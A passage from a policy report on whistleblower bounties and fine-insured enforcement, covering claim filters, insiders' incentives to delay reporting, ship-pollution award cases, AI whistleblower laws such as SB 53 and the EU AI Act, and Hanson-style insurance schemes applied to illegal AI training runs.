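Many common filters screen out claims that are unlikely to succeed, so they do little to stop trivial claims that nearly always succeed. A $10 filing fee would reduce the expected reward for an idling video from about $83 to $73, and most people would probably keep filming. The same fee would have cost the SEC's two prolific filers $120,000.

| Filter | How it reduces trivial claims | Main drawback |
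|---|---|---|
| Harm requirement | Removes the reward for harmless breaches | Harm may be hard to prove, or come too late |
| Minimum penalty | Removes the reward for small cases | Counting each item separately can push a trivial case over the minimum |
| Government consent | Lets officials refuse pointless cases | Officials must read every claim, and may protect favoured companies |
| Notice and time to cure | Lets the violator fix the breach instead of paying | Companies can wait for a notice before obeying |
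| Filing fee | Makes bulk filing expensive | Deters poor informants more than confident professionals |
| Ban on repeat filers | Limits what one person can claim | Excludes skilled investigators, and others can file for them |

Limiting bounties to harmful violations is the most direct way to prevent trivial claims, but claimants need not prove an injury in every case. The car-safety scheme uses a test of likely danger, which an engineer can apply before anyone is hurt.

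Minimum penalties screen out trivial claims only if the legislature also controls how courts count violations. With each lid counted as a violation, Solo Cup's fine would have been about $2 million even at a hundredth of a cent per lid. That is twice the SEC's minimum.

Requiring government consent is more flexible. The Justice Department, for example, can dismiss False Claims Act suits. But a consent requirement would not have saved DEP much work, since inspectors would still have to watch the videos. New York's law partly solves this by letting DEP leave a case to the filer after 45 days. This saves DEP time, but it moves the work to the hearings office and doubles the filer's share.

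### Filters for AI rules

A reporting duty might require AI developers to tell a regulator about large training runs and serious accidents. Many breaches would be minor, such as a report that arrives two days late or a web page that omits a required date. Outsiders could find these breaches by comparing company websites with the text of the law, so giving companies notice and time to fix them would work well. The legislature could also deny bounties for breaches visible on a public website, since the regulator can check those itself.

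A free cure would be too generous to a developer that never filed a report. Suppose preparing a report costs $50,000, and there is a 20% chance that someone notices it is missing. If the developer can cure the breach just by filing late, skipping the report costs only $10,000 on average. Reporting on time would be cheaper only if a late cure carried an extra charge of more than $200,000. Free cures should therefore cover honest mistakes in reports filed on time, and no cure should be available for hiding a training run or lying about its size.

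The law should also count one violation per report. If it instead fined a chatbot's developer $500 for each user who saw an incomplete safety notice, a product with 100 million users would carry a maximum fine of $50 billion. That would give lawyers the same reason to search for mistakes as they had with cup lids.

A ban needs different filters. A period to cure would let a developer keep training until someone noticed, then give it time to hide the evidence. Requiring proof of harm would defeat the purpose of banning something too dangerous to try. Requiring government consent would work better, because officials could check a secret project before the developer hears about the report. Schemes in which an agency grants the award include this step automatically. A minimum penalty would cause no problems if the fines are as large as a ban requires.

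Even a ban can be breached in trivial ways. A developer that miscounts its data might exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations by 1%. The regulator could still fine the developer, but the legislature could reserve bounties for runs at least 10% over the limit, or for deliberate attempts to evade it. People should still be able to file more than one claim under a ban, since someone who has traced one hidden computing cluster may be the best person to find another.

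## Getting insiders to report early and protecting them

An insider can usually choose when to report, and if the bounty rises with the final fine, she can earn more by waiting while the violation grows. Filters that screen out trivial claims don't get serious violations reported any earlier.

### Why an insider might wait

Under the US law on pollution from ships, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation for civil penalties. Officials can pay the informant up to half of those penalties, according to the copy of the law at CustomsMobile. Suppose a violator's penalty grows by $20,000 a day and an insider will receive half of it. Each day she waits adds $10,000 to her award but also carries a 1% risk that she loses all of it, because a colleague reports first or her employer destroys the evidence.

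On day 30, her award would be $300,000. Waiting one more day adds $10,000 and costs her about $3,000 on average (1% of $300,000), so an insider who cares only about money waits. She reports on about day 100, when the award reaches $1 million and the two amounts are equal. If g is the daily growth of the award and h is the daily risk of losing it, she waits t days, where:

h × g × t = g, so t = 1/h

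The growth of the award cancels out. Halving the insider's share therefore wouldn't make her report any sooner, though it might stop her from reporting at all. A higher risk of losing the award would work better. If more colleagues know the secret and the risk rises to 5% a day, she waits only 20 days. Adding a fixed payment, A, to her share also shortens the wait:

t = 1/h − A/g

With the original 1% risk, she waits 40 days if the fixed payment is $600,000, and reports at once if it is $1 million.

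A minimum penalty can also delay reports. The SEC pays informants only if the penalty exceeds $1 million. Under that rule, the insider in this example would have no reward to claim for the first 50 days.

If an insider waited 100 days to report, an illegal 90-day training run would already be over, and the delay would be far too long for a dangerous pathogen experiment.

### Magic pipes and false logbooks

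Awards for reporting ship pollution are the best-documented case of insiders being accused of waiting to report. Ships' engines produce oily waste, and international rules require crews to clean it with a separator or burn the sludge on board, and to record each disposal in an Oil Record Book. Some engineers save time and money by fitting a "magic pipe", a detachable pipe or hose that sends the waste straight into the sea, and hide it before inspectors arrive.

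The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, explains that the United States cannot prosecute foreign ships for dumping waste in international waters, but can prosecute a crew that brings a false Oil Record Book into an American port. A technology law could use the same approach. A regulator may have no power over a training run abroad, but it can punish a company for lying about the run in a report filed at home.

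The judge can award up to half of the criminal fine to a person whose information leads to a conviction (US Code's *Penalties for violations*). Crew members have supplied this information in many ways. On the tanker Chem Faros, an oiler slipped an inspector a note describing the magic pipe and its location. Another crew member kept a secret journal inside a different book, and a third asked a visiting minister to alert the Coast Guard. In February 2011, an engineer on the cargo ship Aquarosa gave investigators in Baltimore a phone with 300 photographs, some showing a pipe discharging oily waste.

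The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto reviewed 100 prosecutions under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS) from 1993 to 2017 and credited informants with 76 of them, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018). The 100 cases brought in over $270 million in sanctions, and 206 informants received more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. The largest total in the firm's own list, *Total APPS Whistleblower Awards* (2021), is $5.25 million, which twelve crew members shared equally in a case against Overseas Shipholding Group.

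These counts come from campaigners for rewards. Stephen Kohn, a partner in the firm, also chaired the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, when he presented similar figures in *Maritime Whistleblowers* (2019). The Justice Department's lower estimate is that informants' reports led to over half of its prosecutions involving separators. Both figures suggest most of these cases depend on crew members, but neither measures the share of all dumping that crew members expose. John Cruden, a former official who oversaw such cases, thought the government was probably seeing only part of the problem.

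Crew members can't easily predict how much they will earn for reporting. In one case, the government asked for the maximum of $750,000 for a single crew member, partly because informants may face reprisals (*Misuga Whistleblower Award* (2021)). In another, it asked for $500,000, about 28.5% of the fine, but the judge granted the request only in part (US District Court for the District of Hawai‘i, *Order Granting Motion to Strike, and Granting in Part Motion for Award* (2021)).

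### Waiting for an American port

Shipping companies complain that crews collect evidence for months and let the dumping continue until the ship reaches the United States, where crew members can claim an award. Michael Chalos, a lawyer for shipowners, says companies spend heavily on compliance but cannot offer their crews more for a report than the government does.

In the Aquarosa case, one of the industry's examples, the ship's operator argued against paying the engineer. It said that over eight months the ship had called at 16 ports, company superintendents had visited four times and outside inspectors twice, yet he had told none of them about the dumping (Maritime Professional, *Whistleblower Awards* (2012)). The ship's owner did not object to an award, and the court gave the engineer $462,500 from the owner's fine. The government asked for him to receive the same amount from the operator's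 fine, and the court was still ruling on that dispute in April 2016, more than five years after he handed over his phone (*Bench Decision Re: Whistleblower Award* (2016)).

A Texas judge partly accepted a similar complaint. The informant had given the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs days after signing a company form that said he knew of no violations. The government asked for $500,000, and the judge awarded $200,000.

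Informants' supporters reply that telling the employer is unsafe. A ship's engineers may have to report dumping to the officers who ordered it. In the Overseas Shipholding case, one engineer had accused the company of wrongdoing and was on his way back to the Philippines when a hotel night clerk helped him contact the Coast Guard. Informants also fear the agencies that recruit crews for many companies. In 2009, a lawyer for four crew members told a court that they could no longer find work as merchant seamen because they had reported their ship.

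Reporting at an earlier port might also achieve little. In the Aquarosa case, the Justice Department argued that very few other countries had any record of prosecuting deliberate dumping, let alone of protecting witnesses. Crew members would therefore wait for an American port whether they were motivated by fear or greed. Letting several American port calls pass while the violation grew would be better evidence of greed. Even if fear explains most of the delay, the ship still pollutes for months, and the remedy is to give crews somewhere safe to report sooner.

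### Rewards that few people claim

The United States has also offered rewards for reporting wildlife crime since the early 1980s, and the laws allow these to be more generous. Gajjar (2017), in *Activating Whistleblowers to Save Wildlife*, a presentation for the National Whistleblower Center, explains that two of the main laws let officials pay from nothing to 100% of what they collect. A third lets them pay for a report even if it never leads to a penalty.

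Officials have rarely used these powers. In a 2016 article that Gajjar reproduces, Kohn found no reported cases, published regulations or application procedures. *Combating Wildlife Trafficking* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined rewards paid by the two main wildlife agencies. The agencies reported only 27 rewards between fiscal years 2007 and 2017, worth $205,500 in total (an average of about $7,600), but could not be sure that their records were complete.

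Both schemes leave payment to someone's discretion, so discretion alone can't explain the difference. In ship pollution cases, prosecutors usually request the award in open court, and crews and their lawyers can see what judges have awarded before. Gajjar reports that informants received awards in 65% of the ship cases. Someone who knows about wildlife smuggling has no comparable record to consult and may never learn that a reward exists. A technology agency with discretion over awards should therefore publish its criteria, its application form and each payment.

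### What happens to people who report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what drives and deters whistleblowers in many industries. The researchers drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and 73% took place in the United States. The researchers filled in 58 facts about each case from interviews, news reports and academic studies, and gave ranges where facts were missing.

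At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and about four fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive, at least 33% a grudge, and 27% a financial motive. The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence of how well bounties work, because only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them.

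Organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers. They unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half and helped those of 17% to 30%. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it.

Famous successes are a poor guide to ordinary reports, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out most people who stayed anonymous, so the 13% figure for those who sought anonymity is almost certainly too low. They also leave out people whose reports had no effect and those who never dared to report. The retaliation figure could be too high, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet investigation. The sample is also small, so even if it were representative, a rate of 57% among 30 people would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

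Other evidence suggests that retaliation is common. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of large, well-known corporate fraud cases, 82% of the employees whose names became public were fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. These harms increase the reward an insider needs to come forward.

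Besides fear of retaliation, another deterrent was doubt that anyone would act on a report, which at least 40% of the 30 whistleblowers felt. A scheme can reduce that doubt by investigating promptly and telling informants what happened to their tips.

### Rewarding earlier reports

The most direct way to keep insiders from waiting is to reward reports of attempts, as the Atomic Weapons Rewards Act does. Suppose a developer orders enough chips for an illegal training run of 10²⁵ operations. The legislature could make the attempt an offence and base the fine on the planned size of the run. An engineer who reported the plan before training began would then earn as much as one who reported the finished model.

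Plans are easier to misread or invent than finished violations. An engineer might mistake a discarded proposal for a real project, or fabricate one. The agency should therefore require proof of some visible step toward carrying out the plan, such as a purchase of chips or a lease on a building.

Deadlines can also encourage early reports. A scheme could pay the full award to anyone who reports within 30 days of finding solid evidence, then reduce it for each day after that. The daily deduction has to exceed the award's daily growth. In the earlier example, the award grows by $10,000 a day, so an insider facing a deduction of $5,000 a day would still gain by waiting. The reduction should also be gradual, because someone who has missed a final deadline has no financial reason to report.

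Investigators can often check how long an informant waited. For example, dated photographs of months of dumping show that the photographer knew about it for months. A fair scheme would not count time when reporting was unsafe, such as the time before a seafarer could leave the ship. In a 2014 case, a company complained that informants had failed to prevent a later discharge, but the judge noted evidence that they may have feared for their safety.

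Maritime Professional proposes that judges should also ask whether the informant told the company first, whether the company had a credible reporting procedure and whether it failed to act. This makes sense where the office that receives internal reports is independent of the people under suspicion, since a manager on shore can stop a leak faster than a prosecutor can. But an informant who must warn the company first may lose her job, and the company may destroy the evidence.

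The SEC gives credit for internal reports without requiring them. If an employee tells her company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her as having reported on the earlier date, so she can warn her employer first without losing priority to a colleague who reports to the SEC before she does. For a violation that could cause irreversible harm, 120 days is far too long, and a legislature might allow a week instead.

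Many insiders report to their employer first. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. This suggests that insiders whose company ignores them will often report to an outsider if they have one to turn to. It doesn't show that internal reporting usually fails, because a company that quietly fixes a problem seldom produces a famous whistleblower.

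### Protecting informants

Anonymity prevents retaliation only if the employer cannot guess who reported. Beri and Baker recommend letting informants report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, and protecting the agency's files from hackers. A lawyer can pass on the agency's questions without naming the client, as in the SEC's program.

Withholding an informant's name protects them better in a company of 10,000 people than on a ship or in a laboratory with six staff, where the content of a report may identify its author. The agency can help by hiding what prompted an inspection. It could inspect several laboratories in the same week, or ask for a broad set of records that includes the ones the informant described.

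Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employer can say it dismissed someone for another reason and did not know she had reported anything. An informant should therefore be able to file a dated, sealed statement with the agency, to use as evidence if she later loses her job.

Bans on retaliation work best for employees with permanent jobs in countries with effective courts. These employees can sue for their jobs and lost wages, though such claims often failed in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Kohn argues that job protection does not work for foreign seafarers, because their home countries often cannot protect their jobs, and that rewards are the only practical alternative. This fits the evidence about recruitment agencies, since an American court can order a company to rehire an employee but can do little if an agency in another country stops offering a seafarer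 work.

Many informants on chip smuggling would be in a similar position. Beri and Baker suggest offering them S visas, which the United States gives to people with crucial information about crime or terrorism, and witness protection for those threatened with violence. US law allows only 250 S visas a year for all such cases, and an informant cannot apply for one without a law-enforcement agency's support. A technology scheme would work better with its own visas and a clear promise about who will receive them.

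Foreign witnesses also need money while a case proceeds. Prosecutors in one ship case praised six informants for staying available in the United States as witnesses. Dimitri Georgantas, a lawyer for shipping companies, says the government has held crews for too long during investigations. An informant who expects to spend a year far from home without wages has another reason to keep quiet. The agency could pay for housing and lost wages from the start, whatever happens to the case.

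Reports that contain secret information need their own channel. An engineer who reports an illegal AI project may have to reveal trade secrets, and a scientist who reports a pathogen experiment may have instructions that nobody should copy. Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Employees of intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern involving classified information to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

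People who don't trust these channels may go elsewhere. Of the four whistleblowers who sought anonymity in Beri and Baker's sample, three gave government secrets to journalists or WikiLeaks. A technology agency should have staff and lawyers with security clearances, and let informants describe where the evidence is instead of taking it with them. That way, informants would break fewer rules, dangerous methods would be less likely to leak, and employers would have less reason to accuse informants of taking trade secrets, as Hyundai accused Kim Gwang-ho.

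### Laws that protect AI insiders

AI employees can have a lot to lose even before they report a violation. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for such employees, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the AI risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

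Some general laws go further, such as New York's, which also protects employees who disclose conduct that poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*). Protection should cover more reports than a bounty does, since a bounty depends on a proven violation. An engineer who honestly believes that a training run is illegal should keep her job even if the run turns out to be just under the limit.

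California's SB 53 protects employees of the largest AI developers who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who installs chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to update the informant every month.

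The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive bans every form of retaliation and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can report to a public authority without telling the company first. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a website for anonymous reports in November 2025.

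Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Grassley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)).

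None of these three measures pays informants. The chip bill is the exception among the measures compared here:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Certain safety staff at the largest AI developers | None |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | Employees, contractors and job applicants, among others | None |
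| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in the Senate | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | None |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed the Senate, pending in the House | Employees who report illegal chip exports | 10% to 30% of the fine |

Other bills could change these protections. In October, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates (Schakowsky, 2026, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*). The FRONTIER Act could affect SB 53 because it would replace state safety laws for the most advanced AI with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bill's two authors has been rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech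 Policy Roundup*). Like the chip bill, these bills will lapse on 3 January unless they become law first.

An employee of an AI company in the United States can earn a bounty only if the violation falls under an older scheme. The SEC has punished two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, so an insider who exposes a similar deception of investors might qualify for an SEC award. But an engineer whose employer files a false safety report with California would get at most legal protection, and no bounty, unless the lie also deceived investors or fell under the False Claims Act.

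## Making offenders able to pay: fines backed by insurance

Even with a bounty law, an engineer who reported her employer would receive little if the employer couldn't pay the fine. Raising the fine also does nothing to deter a violator that is judgment-proof, meaning it already can't pay.

### Why a huge fine can be a small threat

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that could do more damage than they can pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets risks only that amount if it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

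Fines work the same way. A company with assets A can lose only the smaller of A and the fine, F:

expected penalty = p × min(F, A)

Suppose a start-up worth $10 million could make $15 million from an illegal training run, and its owners could move that profit out of the government's reach. The fine is $100 million, and the chance of having to pay is 0.5. Because the start-up can pay only $10 million, the expected penalty is $5 million, and a $1 billion fine would not raise it. Even if a bounty made detection certain, the start-up would lose $10 million to gain $15 million, so no bounty could deter it through fines alone.

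The informant's 30% award would also shrink, from $30 million to $3 million. The insider in the earlier example needed $18 million, so she would stay quiet, and the chance of catching the start-up would fall.

Shavell found the problem less severe where a company can avoid all liability by taking proper care. Most fines for breaking a rule work like this, so a company worth somewhat less than the fine will often still obey. The start-up would still break the rule, because it stands to gain more from doing so than it owns. A rich developer could put itself in the same position by moving a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell's remedy is to make the parent company liable too, which works best if the parent can control what the subsidiary does.

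### Hanson's fine-insured bounties

Hanson would require everyone to have an insurer that guarantees their fines. He proposes this in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* as a new way to enforce criminal law in general:

1. Everyone buys insurance against legal penalties, with cover of at least a few million dollars, from a company that has shown it can pay.
2. The state punishes almost every offence with a fine. The exception is being uninsured, which carries a harsher punishment.
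3. The state sets a fine and a bounty separately for each offence. The fine tells insurers and clients how hard to work to prevent the offence, and the bounty tells hunters how hard to work to catch offenders.
4. Private hunters compete to collect evidence, and the first to convince a court earns the bounty.
5. If the offender doesn't pay the fine, the insurer does, and then punishes the offender in whatever way their contract allows.

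Insurance normally makes people less careful, and the terms of the insurance contract are meant to prevent this. In *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that clients could lower their premiums by agreeing to prison or exile if convicted, or to curfews and email monitoring before any crime occurs. Friends could also agree to all be punished if one of them commits a crime. Insurers would have a reason to look for the cheapest combination of terms that works.

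The effect of compulsory insurance on behaviour depends on whether the insurer can observe the precautions people take. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe their precautions, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability if they had no insurance. Otherwise, the premium stays the same however they behave, and they have less reason to be careful than they would without insurance.

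An insurer that knew about the start-up's illegal training run would charge at least $50 million (half of the $100 million fine), so the start-up couldn't afford to operate. An insurer that didn't know might charge the average for similar companies, which would be $1 million if courts fine 1% of them. The start-up would then break the rule with only $9 million left to lose, or nothing if its contract didn't penalise violations.

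### Applying the system to AI

Andrew Quinn applied Hanson's idea to AI in a 2022 essay. He imagined Arkansas fining anyone who tried to advance AI $1,000 and giving the money to whoever reported them. Setting aside the vagueness of that offence, he argued that the system would suit AI because insurers would make it expensive to be under suspicion, and because fear of being reported by colleagues would discourage people from joining projects. The later Extinction Bounties site proposes much larger fines for training a new frontier model or trying to develop a superbug.

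Quinn compares someone who keeps buying AI chips to a driver who pays more for car insurance because of a record of running red lights. If an insurer raises its estimate of a lab's chance of a $100 million fine from 1% to 5%, the lab's premium rises from $1 million to $5 million before anyone has proved a violation.

In Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, labs that agreed to audits and live monitoring would get cheaper insurance, and those that refused would look increasingly suspicious. In the site's fictional example, an insurer asks a scientist for a quarter of her salary as a premium because it has evidence that her prospective employer cuts corners. Other insurers avoid the company's new staff too, and the company goes bankrupt.

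The site's main evidence comes from aviation, where insurers refused to cover airlines with poor maintenance and training. But an airline gains nothing from a crash and can't hide one, so its insurers have a good record of past losses. A lab that trains an illegal model expects to profit and would hide the project from its insurer as well as from the government. Higher premiums would also punish, without a trial, innocent buyers such as a hospital that needs many chips for medical research.

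An insurer might prefer not to know what a client is doing, because if hunters could obtain its records, they might help to convict the client and leave the insurer to pay the fine. A reader raised this objection to Hanson's proposal, in which he tries to deal with the problem by setting higher fines for clients who choose more privacy. For example, if privacy halves the chance of catching an offence, doubling the fine keeps the expected penalty the same.

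In *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson suggests estimating these multipliers by dividing a country into about 100 regions. Every ten years or so, one region chosen at random would lose most of its privacy, and betting markets would estimate how this changed the measured crime rate. That might work for burglary, but there are too few advanced AI labs for such a comparison to show much.

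Extinction Bounties repeats Quinn's second claim in *The Gist*, that illegal projects with many members are "virtually doomed to fail". Evidence from cartels suggests that careful hiring and shared loyalty can keep a secret for longer than this claim implies.

Insurance could also make people less willing to report. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* predicts that insurers would flag anyone who has taken part in a banned project, even someone who joined to expose it. If this added $1 million to the insider's expected career loss of $1.8 million, the reward she needs would rise from $18 million to $28 million. To prevent this, a legislature would have to stop insurers from penalising informants.

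The site would also let offenders report themselves and collect the bounty. If they pay the fine themselves, the bounty only returns some of their own money. But if an insurer pays a $50 million fine, an offender who collects a $10 million bounty could profit. Hanson would instead give offenders who turn themselves in quickly a smaller fine and no bounty. An offender could still ask a friend to claim the bounty, so the insurance contract would need a penalty larger than the bounty.

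### Payments for silence

In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a hunter discovers that a lab is secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, but the lab offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. By accepting, the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty, and the lab saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off, but the public loses because the training continues. Under Hanson's system, the insurer would have the same reason to pay the hunter, since it would otherwise owe the fine.

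In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson explains why it is hard for an insurer to buy a bounty hunter's silence. The insurer can't be sure that nobody else will find the evidence, or that the hunter won't sell it to someone else. The hunter may be bluffing and recording the conversation to use in court. The hunter can also keep demanding more money, so the insurer has to spread the payments over time.

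The risk from other hunters can be put into numbers. Let r be the chance that someone else exposes the lab after it has bought the hunter's silence. If the hunter's evidence is certain to win in court, silence saves the lab (1 − r) × F on average, and the hunter won't accept less than the bounty, B. A deal is therefore possible only if:

(1 − r) × F > B

With a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty, both sides can gain from a deal unless r, the chance that someone else exposes the violation, is at least 80%. With a $30 million bounty, a 40% chance would be enough to prevent a deal. Competition between hunters therefore offers little protection against such deals when the bounty is small compared with the fine.

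But Hanson expects bounties to be much smaller than fines. The fine has to cover both the harm from the crime and the cost of catching offenders, and competition among bounty hunters pushes that cost towards the bounty. If the bounty were almost as large as the fine, hunting offenders would cause more harm than the offence itself, and legalising the offence might be better.

Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban paying hunters for silence and most contact between hunters and insurers. Hunters could then no longer sell an insurer a warning that its client was about to commit a crime, so they might wait for the crime and collect the bounty instead. Hanson accepts this drawback because he expects insurers to do most of the prevention themselves. Waiting could be disastrous if the crime were a pathogen experiment, so the government would need to pay for reports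 of attempts.

Hanson admits that amateurs who stumble on evidence could evade the ban more easily, but he might not want to prohibit their deals, because amateurs waste little effort on searching. This is a poor answer for dangerous technology, because the amateurs would include insiders, and paying one of them could let a dangerous project continue for years. The insurers in Extinction Bounties' story also set a bad example. After the company fails, they reportedly sell their evidence to its founder for much more than they paid.

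A legislature could make it harder to buy an informant's silence by punishing the payer and letting the informant report the deal, keep the money and claim the bounty. To discourage extortion, this protection should cover only informants who did not ask for the payment. The lab could respond by paying in instalments. If it offered $15 million over ten years, an informant who had received the first $1.5 million would have to choose between a $10 million bounty and the $13.5 million still to come. Hanson's obstacles and a rule like this would make payments for silence riskier, but neither would eliminate them.

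### Whether insurers could cover the fines

Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* predicts that private insurers would quickly emerge to cover most people. That is hard to believe if fines match the expected harm from a possible catastrophe. *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, from the same site, values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, so the expected harm is $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and $82 trillion for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

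The site concedes that nobody could pay such fines, but argues that smaller ones would still change people's careers. It suggests that hunters could claim $1 million per person for each day a project continues, or $50 million a day for a lab with 50 staff. But each claim would need a conviction, which could take years, and a daily fine would give insiders a reason to delay reporting, as in the ship-pollution cases.

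Fines have one advantage over ordinary liability for damage, because a court can impose them for an illegal training run before any disaster happens. That would give an insurer a reason to worry about the violation itself, even when the possible harm is one that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). No victim could sue or collect a judgment after such a harm, and human extinction is the extreme case.

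The fine also only has to be large enough to deter the violator, even if the harm is greater. Even so, if p is 0.5, a leading AI company that hoped to make $10 billion from a violation would need about $20 billion of cover, which insurers might refuse to provide. They have no history of such fines to learn from, and a single ruling that a common training method was illegal could make many of their clients liable at once.

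Investors might supply some of the money instead. Reti and Weil argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that traditional insurance can't handthe extreme risks of frontier AI, and they propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. A similar bond could guarantee a fine, but its investors would have the same trouble as insurers in detecting a secret violation.

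Existing law is another obstacle. According to K&L Gates' *Insurability of Financial Penalties for Personal Data Breaches* (2026), European legal systems generally treat administrative fines as punishments that insurance cannot cover, especially for deliberate violations, though some may allow it when the violator was only negligent. Dillon Eustace's *The insurability of regulatory fines and the doctrine of ex turpi causa* says that companies in England have been unable to claim on their insurance when doing so would help them evade a penalty, while Irish courts have not decided the question. Clyde & Co's *A global guide to the insurability of fines and penalties* (2022), which covers 22 countries, notes that legislators rarely say whether insurers can cover a particular penalty.

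Some insurers sell this kind of cover. Pratapa discusses a 2025 Australian case in which a director's policy covered civil penalties. But WTW's *The insurability of fines and penalties* (2025) reports that courts have become more willing to order people to pay penalties personally, and that insurers may respond with low limits, high deductibles or total exclusions.

A legislature could override these rules by making fine insurance compulsory, but that would not remove the concern behind them, that an insured offender may not suffer. Hanson replies that the insurance contract can punish the offender instead, but few modern courts would enforce a private contract for prison or exile. Without such terms, the insurer could take the start-up's $10 million after a violation, which an ordinary fine would have taken anyway. Insurance would add deterrence mainly before a violation, when the insurer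 could raise the premium or refuse cover.

### People outside the system, and people it could harm

Hanson relies on severe punishment to make uninsured people rare. Extinction Bounties leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, partly on the grounds that conscientious engineers would buy it anyway. They probably would, but they aren't the people who most need deterring. In Shavell's 1986 model, a judgment-proof company that cares only about money never buys voluntary cover, because much of the premium would go towards losses the company could never pay itself.

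Extinction Bounties proposes jail for offenders who still can't pay (*What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*). Jail could deter the start-up's founders where a fine could not, but it relies on the ordinary criminal justice system that fine-insured bounties were supposed to replace.

Fines are harder to collect from foreign offenders. The site claims that insurers would guarantee collection even from "state actors", but an insurer pays only for its own clients, and a foreign government running a secret project has no reason to become a client. Hanson would require tourists and immigrants to have insurers, but that requirement would not cover a laboratory that stays abroad.

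Hunters might also invade people's privacy. Hanson says he is "not sure how to handle privacy and property rights about evidence", and suggests giving hunters extra search powers and temporary exclusive rights to what they find. In an AI or pathogen laboratory, each additional searcher could steal or leak something dangerous. Hanson would make hunters pay for any harm they cause, but a hunter who leaked instructions for making a pathogen would be unable to pay for the harm either. Public investigators with security clearances seem much safer for searching these laboratories.

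A reader of Hanson's original post objected that profit multiplies the injustice already in a legal system. Hanson accepts that people who think the law is bad may not want better enforcement, but he regards choosing good laws as a separate task. He would also keep courts sceptical of both sides' evidence and make faking evidence a serious crime. Insurance could also protect innocent people by giving every defendant a wealthy insurer with a reason to fight a weak case. Joshua Kidden had no such backer when the Macdaniel gang framed him for £40.

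But Hanson also suggests that courts might drop juries and accept weaker proof once private hunters replace the police. That would be a mistake when hunters profit from convictions. Extinction Bounties proposes limiting the system to a few catastrophic risks, arguing that such strict enforcement is too powerful for everyday life. That limit would expose fewer people to wrongful fines, but each fine could be ruinous.

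### Partial substitutes already in use

Governments already use simpler ways to guarantee payment. The next table compares some of them for the $10 million start-up, assuming a $100 million fine and a 30% award:

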